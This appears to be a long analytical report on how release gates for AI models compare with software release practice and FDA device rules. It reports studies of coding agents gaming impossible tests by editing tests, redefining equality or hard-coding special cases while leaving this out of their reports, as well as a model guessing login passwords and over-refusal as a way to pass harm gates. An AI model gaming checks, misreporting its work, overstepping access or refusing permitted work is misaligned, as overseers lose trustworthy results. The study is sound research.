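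The most informative check is to run old models on the new test. SpaceXAI could use MASK-Rectified to grade two models that exceeded the old limit, Grok Code Fast 1 and the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4 Fast, and two that did not, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. If Grok Code Fast 1 fell from 71.9% to 2%, most of its apparent lies were probably role-playing, and the original test was badly flawed. If it fell only to 60%, the new grading made little difference and Grok 4.5 really is far more honest. If the two models that failed the old test scored around 10% and the two that passed scored around 4%, a new limit of about 7% would be roughly as strict as the old one, but a 50% limit would pass all four.

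## Gates in software release engineering

AI companies set their first thresholds with little experience of how release gates work in practice, but software companies have far more. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that Google was running over 50 million test cases a day. Some companies have also published detailed accounts of how their gates failed.

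### From a code change to all users

A change to a program first has to pass automated tests. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that all of a project's tests at Google have to pass before an engineer can add code to it, and again before the team can release it. Staff also review the known bugs and mark the worst ones as release-blocking. The company then gives the new version to a small share of users, a step called a canary, and compares its errors and crashes with those of the old version. It expands the rollout in stages if the error and crash rates look good, and software automatically restores the old version (a rollback) if they cross a limit.

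| Step | What stops the release | Can other strengths outweigh a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Any failed test | No, unless someone reruns or disables the test |
| Bug review | A release-blocking bug | Yes, while staff decide whether the bug deserves the label, but not afterwards |
| Gradual rollout | Too many errors or crashes | Yes, for a small increase within the limit |
| Automatic rollback | A measurement beyond its limit | No |

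Even when the rule about release-blocking bugs is strict, deciding whether a bug counts as release-blocking can be compensatory, because staff can weigh its seriousness against the value of shipping on time. Automatic rollback leaves less room for such trade-offs because nobody has to make a decision while the new version is failing.

Rollback also means the earlier gates don't need to be as reliable. If a company can withdraw a bad version within ten minutes, releasing it does much less harm than if the release were permanent.

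### Error budgets

Google's engineers set an availability target for each service and treat the gap between the target and 100% as an allowance for failure, called the error budget. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target allows 0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes of complete outage. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) counts requests instead, so the same target allows 1,000 errors per million requests.

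Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the goal as making a service reliable enough but no more reliable than it needs to be, rather than minimizing outages. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an excerpt from Google's text on running large services, says engineers and product developers try to use the error budget to release features as fast as they can.

Suppose a new feature brings a service down for 20 minutes on day 3, and another causes a 15-minute outage on day 12. The team has about 8 minutes left in its budget and can keep releasing. On day 20, a third release causes a 10-minute outage, which brings the total to 45 minutes and exceeds the budget. Under a policy like Thurgood's, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs. If the budget covers a rolling 30-day window and nothing else fails, releases resume around day 33, when the first outage drops out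 of the window.

Until day 20, the rule is compensatory. The team accepted 35 minutes of outage in exchange for two features, and good days made up for bad ones. The budget also counts a 10-minute outage for everyone the same as a 100-minute outage for a tenth of users. Once the total passes 43.2 minutes, the rule becomes non-compensatory, and no feature, however valuable, can justify a release.

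In practice, the cutoff for freezing releases is less strict. Thurgood's policy already requires a formal review and an urgent repair when a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, or about 9 minutes. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how to calculate the budget or what to do when it runs out. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze the standard response to a series of bad releases but also a last resort, and suggests alternatives such as spending more of the team's time on reliability. In another Google Cloud example, half of a service's requests fail for an hour and nobody can find the cause. The engineers investigate for a week before they pause feature releases.

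An error budget limits the total harm from a series of releases, unlike the per-release risk cutoffs that Huemer criticized. The team counts outages as they happen, so it doesn't have to estimate each risk in advance.

Teams can also make the error budget last longer by releasing gradually. A fault that would take the whole service down for 20 minutes uses only 12 seconds of the budget if it reaches 1% of users.

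### Tests that fail at random

Engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code, for example because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so around 15 would fail because of flakiness, and a gate that required every test to pass would block nearly every release of sound code.

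About 84% of the pass-to-fail changes Google observed involved a flaky test. A developer who dismissed every new failure as random would be right most of the time, and Micco writes that developers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests. Parry (2023) warns in *Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases* that even a flaky test can point to a real fault. A strict gate can become quite lax in practice once people stop trusting its results.

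One response is to run the failed test again. Google let developers label a test as flaky, so that it counted as a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, this cuts false alarms to 0.1%. But if a real bug made the program fail half the time, the test would fail three times in a row only 12.5% of the time, so the rule would usually let the bug through. Rerunning tests is also slow, since three runs of a 15-minute test take 45 minutes.

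A second response is quarantine. When a test becomes too unreliable, a tool at Google stops it from blocking releases and files a bug for developers to fix it. RWX's *Strategies for Handling Flaky Tests* distinguishes this from skipping the test, which has the same effect as deleting it. A quarantined test still runs, so anyone who checks the results can see if it begins to fail every time. Google's engineers were introducing flakiness about as fast as they were fixing it, so repairs alone would not empty the quarantine.

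These figures are from 2016, and Google may have improved since. The underlying problem is worse for AI safety tests, though, because a language model's answers normally vary from run to run, and an AI company usually can't remove that randomness from a test as software engineers often can.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company's Falcon sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

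CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to communicate with each other. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule CrowdStrike sent out had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field. One of the two new rules on July 19 required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

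The update had passed the Content Validator, a program that checks new rules before CrowdStrike sends them out. The validator checked rules as if the sensor would supply all 21 inputs in the definition, so it accepted a rule that used the 21st. Earlier tests had also missed the problem. CrowdStrike had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, and more tests with the same wildcard would also have passed.

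CrowdStrike had a good safeguard against this kind of mistake but did not use it for the faulty update. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code and did not roll out in stages. These updates went out faster because delays leave customers exposed to new attacks. But the sensor could crash on bad data just as it could on bad code, so the classification was a poor guide to the risk.

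CrowdStrike released the update partly because it trusted the validator. It also relied on a stress test in March and four earlier updates of the same type, which had all gone well but had not tested the 21st field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the sensors to be back online.

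Within days, CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list. It also began testing every field with specific values, changed the validator, and introduced canaries and staged rollout for this type of update. Staged rollout would probably have helped most, because it can catch a fault that nobody predicted. The crashes began almost at once, so releasing the update to 1% of computers first would very likely have revealed them.

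### Approval by outside boards

Many companies also require a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team, to approve each change. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DORA research program, reports no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. It does report support for the idea that heavy approval processes make things worse. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

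Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a British financial regulator's finding that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board did not reject a single change in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a gate is useless, because teams may prepare more carefully or hold back their riskiest changes when they know a board will review them.

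DORA's findings are correlations, and a company with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. The board might then have prevented some failures without bringing the company's failure rate below average. Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no benefit from sending every change to a board, but did find a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability. The evidence is therefore against giving every change the same heavy review, but not against review in general.

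DORA's research on change boards is also weak evidence against outside testing of AI models. People on a change board are often too far from the work to understand a change, and they rely largely on what the team tells them. But SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own tests on OpenAI's models and found faults. An outside committee that only read the company's summary would have been closer to what DORA studied.

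### Coding agents that get around the tests

Automated tests work as a gate only if whoever writes the code can't easily change the tests or pass them without doing what the task requires. AI coding agents can often do both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they do by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but a test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating.

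Some tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and others from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) later ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks with a different setup. Anthropic used its own set of impossible coding problems for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Share passed by cheating |
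|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one wrong test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one wrong test | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own set | 37.5% |

The rates depend heavily on the tasks and the instructions, so they aren't a ranking of the models. An instruction against such tricks cut the rate for Claude Mythos Preview to 20%. In Ghosh's study, adding the sentence "This session is recorded." reduced the number of tasks on which Sonnet cheated from 22 of 60 to 6, and telling Sonnet not to write special cases for the tests reduced the number to 1.

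Agents also differ in how they cheat. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models of 2025 mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. The newer Claude models in Ghosh's study added a special case to the program, such as code that returns the demanded answer for one input and works normally otherwise. They never left an edited test behind. In 16 of 55 cases the agent added the special case before running any tests, so it was not reacting to repeated failures. The agents always admitted the special case when asked for a final report, but without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of 52 cases.

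Making the tests read-only stops an agent from editing them but not from writing code that special-cases them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but the agents did worse on the solvable tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

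Agents seem to delete tests much less often in ordinary work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted code contributions in 391 Java projects. Contributions made with an agent added tests more often than purely human ones, and their odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times those of human contributions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents changed tests, and only 3 removed any. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked through 504 steps and never marked a test to be skipped.

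Most real tasks have an honest solution, so an agent has less reason to cheat. The first two studies also covered fixes that developers had accepted or could inspect. A reviewer would probably notice a deleted test, but a test that checks less than it seems to is harder to notice. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 26% for other developers. Mocks are simple stand-ins for real parts of a program. They are often useful, but a test that replaces too much of the program may pass when the real parts don't work together.

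*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of gap directly. Agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features as a user would. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. A team that lets an agent write the code therefore needs held-out tests too.

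### What carries over to AI models

Staged rollout also works well for AI models. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back for 24 hours to run about a dozen quick assessments before letting its staff use the model as an agent. The assessments found no reason to stop, but the most worrying behavior appeared only during monitored use by employees. Anthropic explained that the worst behavior was rare and that long tasks were hard to simulate. A gradual rollout can find such problems because it provides far more trials than a test suite. By the rule of three, a company needs about three million conversations to be fairly sure of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million. If its users have 100 million conversations a day, a rollout to 1% of them would provide that many in three days.

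A canary release only helps if someone recognizes the harm. Bad answers are harder to detect than computer crashes because they may please the people who receive them. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update were a kind of canary, and they didn't reveal the problem. Testing with a small group of ordinary users may also reveal little about what skilled attackers will do after the full release.

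Error budgets could work for harms that are frequent, minor and reversible. A company might allow its agents a certain number of unapproved file changes per million tasks, and halt new releases once the agents exceed that number. An error budget would not make sense for help with biological weapons, because a single failure may be too many and the company may never hear about it.

The comparison is weakest on repair. CrowdStrike could find the missing 21st input and add a check for it. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. These tasks rewarded the model for guessing, and the habit spread to other computer tasks. In a test for this habit, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details every time. Anthropic could identify the faulty tasks, but it could not remove their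 effect from the finished model. It withheld about half of its computer-use training environments from future runs until it could improve them.

A company can train a model further to correct a fault, but the same training may change other behavior. The company also cannot follow DORA's advice to release small changes separately, because a new model is one very large batch. If the model behaves badly, the company has no list of edits to undo one by one.

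Rollback works for a model on the developer's own servers, as it did for the GPT-4o update, if the old model is still available. But it can't undo harm already done, and it doesn't work for published weights, because people can keep and share their copies. A developer that plans to publish weights could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it can still withdraw the model.

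## Gates in medical device regulation

A faulty hip implant, like a model whose weights are public, is hard to take back. Patients who already have the implant may need another operation. Device regulators therefore put much of their effort into deciding which devices companies may sell. US law has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this job since 1976.

### Weighing and minimums in device law

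The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, need premarket approval. The company submits evidence, usually including clinical trials, and the FDA decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the agency judges safety by weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable injury or illness, so there is no fixed minimum level of safety.

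The FDA's central test for medical devices is compensatory, meaning that a large enough benefit can offset a serious risk. For example, the FDA could approve a heart pump that kills 5 of every 100 patients but saves 30 who would otherwise have died. It would not approve a wrinkle-smoothing device with the same death rate, because the benefit is too small.

Some requirements for medical device approval are non-compensatory. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the agency must refuse premarket approval if the company's manufacturing methods or facilities break FDA's quality rules, however useful the device is.

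Most other devices that need a review go through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device of its choosing that is already legally on the market. If the two have different intended uses, the new device fails, however well it works. If they have the same intended use but different technology, the FDA asks whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions and whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

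This is a relative gate, but the company chooses what to compare its device with. An AI company's incumbent is normally its latest model, while a device maker can pick a competitor's product or one that is decades old. The comparison also isn't completely strict, because the FDA can accept a somewhat higher risk in return for a larger benefit when the technology differs.

Manufacturers in many countries also follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable, based on how severe and how likely each harm is. Suppose it sets a limit of one serious injury per 100,000 uses for an infusion pump, and estimates the risk at one in 20,000. It has to reduce the risk, first by changing the design if possible, then with protections such as alarms, and finally with warnings. If this brings the risk down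 to one in 60,000 and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it if the medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer whose device exceeds a risk limit must try to reduce the risk before it can argue that the risk is worth tolerating. This is stricter than a weighted sum, which would let the manufacturer cite the device's benefits without attempting a fix. It is looser than a true non-compensatory gate, because the manufacturer can still make that argument afterwards. The manufacturer also sets the limit itself, much as AI companies do.

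Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. A manufacturer therefore can't stop reducing a device's risks just because they are within a limit. This removes some of the incentive to aim for a score barely above the minimum, although "as far as possible" is much harder to check than a numerical limit.

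| Rule | What benefits can't offset | Where benefits count |
|---|---|---|
| US premarket approval | Breaking the manufacturing quality rules | In deciding whether the device is safe |
| US 510(k) route | A different intended use from the predicate | In some comparisons between different technologies |
| ISO 14971 | Failing to attempt practicable repairs | For risks still over the limit after those repairs |
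| EU regulation, Annex I | Failing to reduce risks as far as possible | For all the risks that remain |

### The IDx-DR trial

The evidence for diagnostic software can include a numerical gate. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of a patient's eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It tells the clinic whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor reading the images.

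*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Experts graded separate, more detailed photographs of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with usable results from both the system and the experts, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had the eye disease it was designed to detect and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Under the statistical model chosen in advance, sensitivity (the share of sick people the system detects) was 87.2% and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) was 90.7%.

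The trial used a conjunctive rule, which required the system to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. Averaging the two would have been a poor substitute, because a system with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a higher average than one with 75% and 77.5%, but misses four out of ten people who need treatment.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system beat its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal test was easier to pass because it required only strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, with a 2.5% chance of error on each. With this many participants, a score of about 81% on each measure would have been enough.

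The trial's 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the result is strong evidence that the system detects more than 75% of cases, but not that it detects more than 85%. To show the latter with the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed almost 900 people with the disease instead of 198. The lower end of the interval for specificity, 88.3%, is well above the higher endpoint.

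A conjunctive rule also makes failure by bad luck more likely. The researchers planned for at least an 85% chance of passing each measure if the system performed as they expected. Because different patients determine the two results, the chance of passing both could have been as low as 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

The system's measured sensitivity depends on how missing results are counted. Forty participants had no complete expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which still passes the formal test but is below 85%. In another 33 cases, the system couldn't read the photographs, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%. This is harsh, because a clinic that gets no result knows to send the patient elsewhere. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system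 IDx-DR* compares the system with eye doctors' examinations and also finds that both measures fall when missing and unreadable pictures are counted.

The trial had better protection against overfitting than most AI safety tests. An outside contractor locked the system before the study and kept the results out of reach of IDx, the developer. Nobody analyzed the data early. IDx therefore could not try several versions and report the best one, or adjust the system after seeing which patients it missed. IDx did pay for the study, and the researchers designed it with the FDA's input on the endpoints and statistics.

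Testing in real clinics also gave a lower detection rate than testing on a laboratory dataset, where an almost identical system had detected 97% of cases. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to stricter expert grading and partly to the photographs, which ordinary clinic staff took after four hours of training. A gate based on the laboratory score alone would have relied on an overestimate of how well the system worked in use.

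The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of this trial. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor also interpreting the image.

### Changing an AI device after approval

IDx-DR stayed locked throughout its trial, but developers usually want to retrain an AI system as they collect more data. Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets a company instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later update follows the plan, the company can release it without another review.

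FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the guidance now in force. It covers all the main approval routes, including De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with no predicate (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan has the same basic parts as in the 2024 edition, which describes the process in detail.

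The company first lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from a new camera. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its original intended use.

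The company then writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. The protocol covers where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which measures the company will use, and the result each update must reach. The company must keep test data away from the model's developers. If it plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about the data, which is the problem the reusable holdout addresses.

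Finally, the company assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Two updates that are harmless alone may interfere with each other, so approving them one at a time wouldn't be enough.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. If the manufacturer retrains it to give fewer false alarms, the update passes only if it significantly reduces them and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 points. An update that detects less than 88% fails, however much it reduces false alarms. Within the margin, the rule allows some loss of sensitivity, so missing up to 20 more in every 1,000 emergencies may be acceptable if nurses hear far fewer false alarms.

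The 2024 guidance also recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. This limits slow decline better than either comparison alone, but a device can still gradually lose much of an earlier improvement. If updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and later ones lower it to 93.5% and then 92%, each of the later versions is within 2 points of the one before and better than the original, yet the device has lost 3 of the 5 points it gained. Feng and colleagues proposed comparing each update with every approved version, which would detect this loss.

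If an update misses its target and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the update. It may rerun the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged file that scrambled the labels on the test images. This is stricter than rerunning a flaky test until it passes, because somebody has to find the cause first. But the manufacturer does the investigating, and it has an obvious interest in finding an innocent explanation.

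If a company departs from its plan without permission, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, legal terms for products that may not be sold. The agency could seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

The company also can't easily rewrite the plan, because the FDA expects that most changes to it will need a new review. If xAI's limit on lying had been part of such a plan, xAI would have had to persuade a regulator before removing it.

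The FDA approves the gate and the company applies it to each update, a sensible division of work that avoids a delay of months for every retraining. But the FDA doesn't check each result before release, and it doesn't plan to re-examine past updates when the company next applies for something. As a result, a company could probably grade its own tests too generously for a while before anyone noticed.

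In one version of the intensive care example, the retrained model unexpectedly predicts instability before it begins, which the original couldn't do. Nobody had planned for this ability or written a test for it, so the manufacturer needs a new review before advertising it. AI companies also often discover new abilities after training, but they don't need a regulator's permission to announce them at launch.

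### Regulators and generative AI in 2026

Change control plans are spreading beyond the United States. On August 6, 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for adopting them. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the forum also restricts changes to those within the device's original intended use, and that it acknowledges the plans complicate the first review for both the regulator and the company.

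Generative AI fits this system less well. A device that writes free text can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can list all the questions in advance. On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should regulate such devices. Its 26 questions include some about AI agents and about testing a device's competence before release. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper isn't guidance.

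Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This approach could work as well as a staged software rollout for frequent mistakes that doctors can recognize, but it would be riskier for mistakes that look like ordinary illness. If a chatbot wrongly reassures people with early cancer, their doctors may not connect a late diagnosis with a conversation months earlier.

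The developer of a general-purpose model used in these devices could give the FDA a confidential file about the model, and companies that build medical products on it could refer to that file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use. The company selling a device would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

A device maker that builds on another company's AI model is responsible for a product whose most important part it does not own. If the model's developer replaces it, the device maker's test results may no longer apply. The device maker would probably need the right to keep using a fixed version, or at least enough warning to repeat its tests.

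The FDA hasn't settled these questions. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in its 2027 fiscal year. It also plans to finalize broader guidance, in draft since January 2025, on managing AI devices throughout their life.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

The history of the 510(k) route shows a risk of relative gates. When the current system began in 1976, thousands of devices were already on sale, and companies could use them as predicates even though the FDA had never reviewed their safety. A device cleared by comparison with one of these could then become a predicate itself.

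*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and wear could release metal particles into the surrounding tissue. The implant's ancestry ran through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using.

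DePuy did not have to test the ASR XL in patients before selling it in the United States. It recalled the ASR XL and a related implant worldwide in 2010, after data from a British registry showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people had received one of the two implants.

Comparing a new device with more than one predicate (an older device already on the market) can cause a problem similar to the drift that a margin allows, though the mechanism is somewhat different. A hip implant can resemble one predicate in the shape of its cup and another in its materials, so every part has a precedent even though nobody has tested the combination. A new AI model could have the same problem if a company justified its release by pointing to one older model with similar abilities and another with similar safeguards.

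If a device proves dangerous after others have used it as a predicate, those later devices don't automatically lose their clearance. Someone has to check which of its descendants share the fault. In 2016, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, so manufacturers could no longer rely on comparison with a predicate.

### Recalls by approval route

It is harder to say whether the 510(k) route lets through more dangerous devices overall. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 71% had come through the 510(k) route, 19% had come through premarket approval, and 7% had been exempt from review.

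These figures led to strong criticism of the 510(k) route, but they don't measure the risk per device. Far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval. If 98% of devices took the 510(k) route and accounted for 71% of serious recalls, a 510(k) device would be less likely than the average device to have a serious recall.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared recall rates for devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled about 11% of the devices cleared through 510(k) and 27% of those with premarket approval, the stricter review. Premarket approval is for devices that keep people alive or stay inside the body, so a small fault is more likely to matter, and companies and regulators probably watch them more closely. The higher recall rate therefore doesn't show that stricter review makes devices worse.

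How 510(k) clearance compares with premarket approval also depends on the type of device. In a 2016 study of orthopedic products, Day, Park and colleagues found that those cleared through 510(k) were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as those with premarket approval. Comparing products with similar uses is more informative than comparing pacemakers with bandages, but even within orthopedics the two routes handle different devices.

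Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by looking only at 510(k) devices. Devices whose predicates had already had the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have one too. This is better evidence that faults can pass down a chain of comparisons. Some kinds of device may be hard to make safely, which would raise the risk for both the old device and the new one. Even so, a regulator could use a predicate's recall as a reason to examine the new device more closely.

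*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that 60 had been involved in 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses and measurements were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices without reported testing on patients or patient data had more recalls than devices with it.

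A recall rate of about 6% isn't alarming in itself, because many recalls require a company to correct its software but don't involve any injury. The timing of the recalls is more worrying, because faults that appear within a year are often ones that better testing could have found. Most AI devices go through 510(k), where a company can often get clearance without a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

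### Narrow claims about what a device does

A company can make a gate easier to pass by making narrower claims for its device. IDx-DR's authorization covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. These limits made the test manageable, and clinics could see exactly which patients the evidence covered.

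The narrow claim also leaves out other eye diseases. In the trial, the system didn't flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 people with possible signs of macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues note that the system wasn't meant to find these diseases, so none of these cases counts as an error. But a patient who hears that the test found nothing may conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

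Doctors in the United States may also legally use a device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, although the manufacturer generally can't promote such uses. If many doctors do this, the company can make money from a use it never had to test. A narrow claim therefore limits the company's advertising more than it limits how doctors use the device.

A device maker has to commit to its claim before the review, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 had already exceeded the limit on lying when xAI explained that the model was mainly for coding. A device company that failed a test could also narrow its claim, but it would have to put the new claim on the label and persuade the FDA to accept it.

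### What AI companies don't have

Medical device regulation and AI development differ most in who decides whether a product can be released. A device maker that thinks its product is safe enough still needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In Europe, independent organizations called notified bodies review the riskier devices. Manufacturers pay them fees, which gives them some reason to be accommodating. AI companies let outsiders test their models but make the final release decision themselves.

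Device law also defines the product. The FDA authorizes a particular device for a stated use, and the authorization letter identifies any change control plan by its title and version number. A company can't test one version and then decide for itself that a much stronger one is the same product, as Google seems to have done with Gemini 3 Deep Think. Such a definition is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people may use for law, coding and medical advice. Regulators can set a minimum sensitivity for detecting one eye disease, but there is no equivalent number for everything a chatbot might do.

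If a manufacturer learns that a device it has sold may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also require AI companies to report certain serious incidents, but a model deleting a customer's files or misreporting its work will usually not be serious enough to count.

Incident reports have limits even for medical devices, because doctors and patients miss many problems and nobody knows how many uses went well. The registry that exposed the ASR XL worked better because it recorded both implants and repeat operations, so researchers could calculate a failure rate and compare it with the rates for other hip implants. The closest equivalent for AI would be an independent count of serious failures per million tasks for each model. AI companies have much of the data this requires, but outsiders can't calculate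 the figure without their cooperation.

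## What blocking costs and which alternatives exist

Strict review of medical devices keeps some patients waiting for a device that would have helped them. Blocking the release of an AI model likewise keeps it from some people it would have helped. But an AI company can still use a blocked model internally, whereas a device maker has no use for an implant it can't sell.

### What users lose

If the company can repair the fault, blocking the model loses only the benefits it would have brought during the delay. If the model would bring benefits worth 100 units a year and the repair takes six weeks, the loss is about 12 units.

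Blocking a release can also delay safety benefits. Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. That was roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026). If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, many of those flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer.

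Users also miss any improvements in the blocked model's own behavior. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a gate that allowed no regressions would have blocked Astra. But Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. At the rates OpenAI measured, using Sol for another ten million tasks would have led to about 7,000 more serious flags than using Astra.

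A gate that counts only harmful answers creates a different problem. The easiest way to pass is to make the model refuse more requests, and a model that refused all of them would get a perfect score.

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4% | 1% |
| Medium | 2% | 3% |
| Strict | 0.5% | 9% |

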